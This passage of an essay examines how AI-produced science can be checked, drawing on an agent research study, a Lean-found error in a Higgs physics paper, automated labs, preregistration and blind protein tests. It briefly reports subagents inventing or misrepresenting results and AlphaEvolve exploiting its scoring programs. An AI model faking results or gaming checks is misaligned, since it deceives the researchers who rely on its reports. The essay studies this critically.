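Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. Mestre's team has not published its findings, so outsiders can't compare the two.

The available evidence makes it plausible that Claude found the repeats without help. Several of Anthropic's models could identify them when given the DNA, and a team that included Stanford researchers found similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes in the same week, using a model trained only on DNA. But Anthropic ran the test of its own models, and a model that can spot the repeats unaided might still have had help in deciding which enzyme to look at. A laboratory experiment can't settle whether Claude had help, because ART will behave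 the same way whoever discovered it. As with the Erdős problems, checking the result does not show that it is new, and here the earlier work was not in the literature, so a search could not have found it.

### Machine-learning papers graded by experts

Machine learning experiments run on computers, so they are usually cheaper and faster than laboratory work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could use such experiments to answer real research questions. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

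One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, further credit for experiments and full web access.

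Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personalities scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1. Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve of the project's collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would score at least a weak accept.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result, but they misjudged what the experiments showed. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and abandoned them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called "a huge leap".

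Rerunning the agent's code would have confirmed its numbers and missed this fault. In Lean, the agent would have had to prove that no such detector exists, and after six failed attempts it would still have had a `sorry` in place of the proof. Empirical researchers rarely have such a clear marker of the gap between their results and their conclusion, so they depend on readers to notice the gap.

AI reviewers noticed many of the faults. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also caution that they can't tell how good the AI reviewer was. It rejected two bad papers, but it might have rejected a good one too.

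The agents showed little sign of dishonesty. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, and the coordinating agent caught all five. The agents began with exciting claims and gave them up when the data did not support them. This is encouraging for anyone worried that agents will fake results, but an honest agent can still reach a wrong conclusion through poor judgement.

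Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The task also required a paper, so an agent could not just report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Stronger models may do better, but the team could not test Fable 5, a stronger model from Claude's developer, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of research.

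Ordinary peer review would have been a less reliable test. NeurIPS, where the original authors had submitted their papers, has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and rerunning the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could therefore submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

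### Checking the mathematics in a physics paper

Lean can still help with part of scientific work, because many theories involve long mathematical derivations. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes an error in a widely cited 2006 paper. Tooby-Smith chose the paper because it looked easy to formalize and likely to be correct.

The standard theory of particle physics has one Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second. Its "potential" gives an energy for every combination of values of the two fields, and this energy must have a lowest possible level, or the fields could go on losing energy forever. The potential has the form

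V = K · J₂ + K² · J₄

where K, which is never negative, measures the overall size of the fields. J₂ and J₄ depend only on what one can think of as their direction. The 2006 paper claimed that the energy has a floor exactly when, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

This condition guarantees a floor in each direction. If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest energy in that direction is −J₂²/(4J₄). But the floor can drop without limit as the direction changes, so no single floor works for all directions. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, some directions at a small angle θ from a certain line have J₂ of about −θ and J₄ of about θ⁴/4. The floor is then about −1/θ², which is −100 when θ is 0.1 and −10,000 when θ is 0.01.

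Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues have since corrected *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, and they thank Tooby-Smith in a footnote. The current version adds the missing condition that, in these borderline cases, J₂² must be at most some fixed multiple of J₄ wherever J₂ is negative. Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work because it matters only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists consider only the J₄ part.

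As far as Tooby-Smith knows, this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has exposed in a physics paper. Since the paper was one of the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalize, he worries that there are many more errors. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it is reason enough to formalize other papers. He wrote the Lean code without extensive use of AI, so such work could now go much faster with it.

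No proof can show that a second Higgs field exists. Tooby-Smith marks his definitions of the fields and the potential as inputs, and Lean checks only what follows from them. Maniatis and colleagues note that their analysis ignores quantum effects, which a more detailed study would have to include. For evidence about actual particles, they cite experiments such as searches at the LEP collider near Geneva, which had shown that any charged Higgs particle in such a model must have a mass above about 78.6 GeV, about 84 times that of a proton. Formalization can spare experimenters from testing predictions that don't follow from the theory, but they still have to test the rest.

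### How far science can close the gap

Optimists can point out that science has always relied on fallible tests and has made progress anyway. AI and automation could also make those tests much better.

Automated laboratories mainly reduce cost and delay. King describes two early "robot scientists", Adam and Eve. Adam studied yeast. It chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them with robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Eve did something similar for the early stages of drug discovery. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that with today's most autonomous systems, the scientist's role can shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

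Robots can also make results depend less on the setting, because they follow the same procedure each time and can record every step. But King warns that automation can reproduce errors, as it did at the A-Lab, and may connect an AI system's reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Automation could therefore make the side effects of checking worse.

King also argues that nature is honest, in that experimental data may be noisy or confusing but the physical world does not try to deceive the experimenter. Even so, an AI system rewarded for positive results could exploit a flaw in the instruments or the analysis, much as AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring programs. Proof checking carries a similar risk, because a hostile author can search for bugs in the kernel.

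Preregistration reduces false acceptance. Researchers publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data, so they can't try different analyses until one works. If someone runs 20 independent analyses on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Preregistration is more important for AI than for people because an agent can run 20 analyses in minutes and report the best. It is also easy to arrange. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues registered its hypotheses and later reported a negative result.

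Blind tests reduce false acceptance too, and can reduce the work of checking. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict the shapes of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Nobody can adjust a prediction to fit the answer, and a single measured structure can test every team's prediction. The results of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 contest convinced many biologists of its accuracy. But CASP requires other people to have already measured the answers, and no one will have done that for most of the questions an agent might choose for itself.

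A laboratory can also test new designs blind. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, measured twice how strongly each of Claude's designs bound to its target, without knowing which version of Claude had produced it. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, 22.6% to 35.1% of the designs worked, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with 10 to 15% in a typical project. Claude had access to the contest entries for four of the six targets that came from design contests, but was instructed not to use them.

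Most of the designs failed, but this hardly matters if the next step is always a laboratory test and a company needs only a few that work. An open-ended mandate suits this kind of search. However, a protein that binds well in a laboratory test may still be useless or harmful in a patient.

Independent replication tests whether a result depends on its setting and makes earlier results easier to build on. Automation could make it affordable. If a replication cost $100 instead of $1,000, checking the 6,900 positive results from 100,000 hypotheses would cost about $690,000. But the second laboratory would need different equipment, materials and analysis software, because otherwise it could repeat the first one's mistakes.
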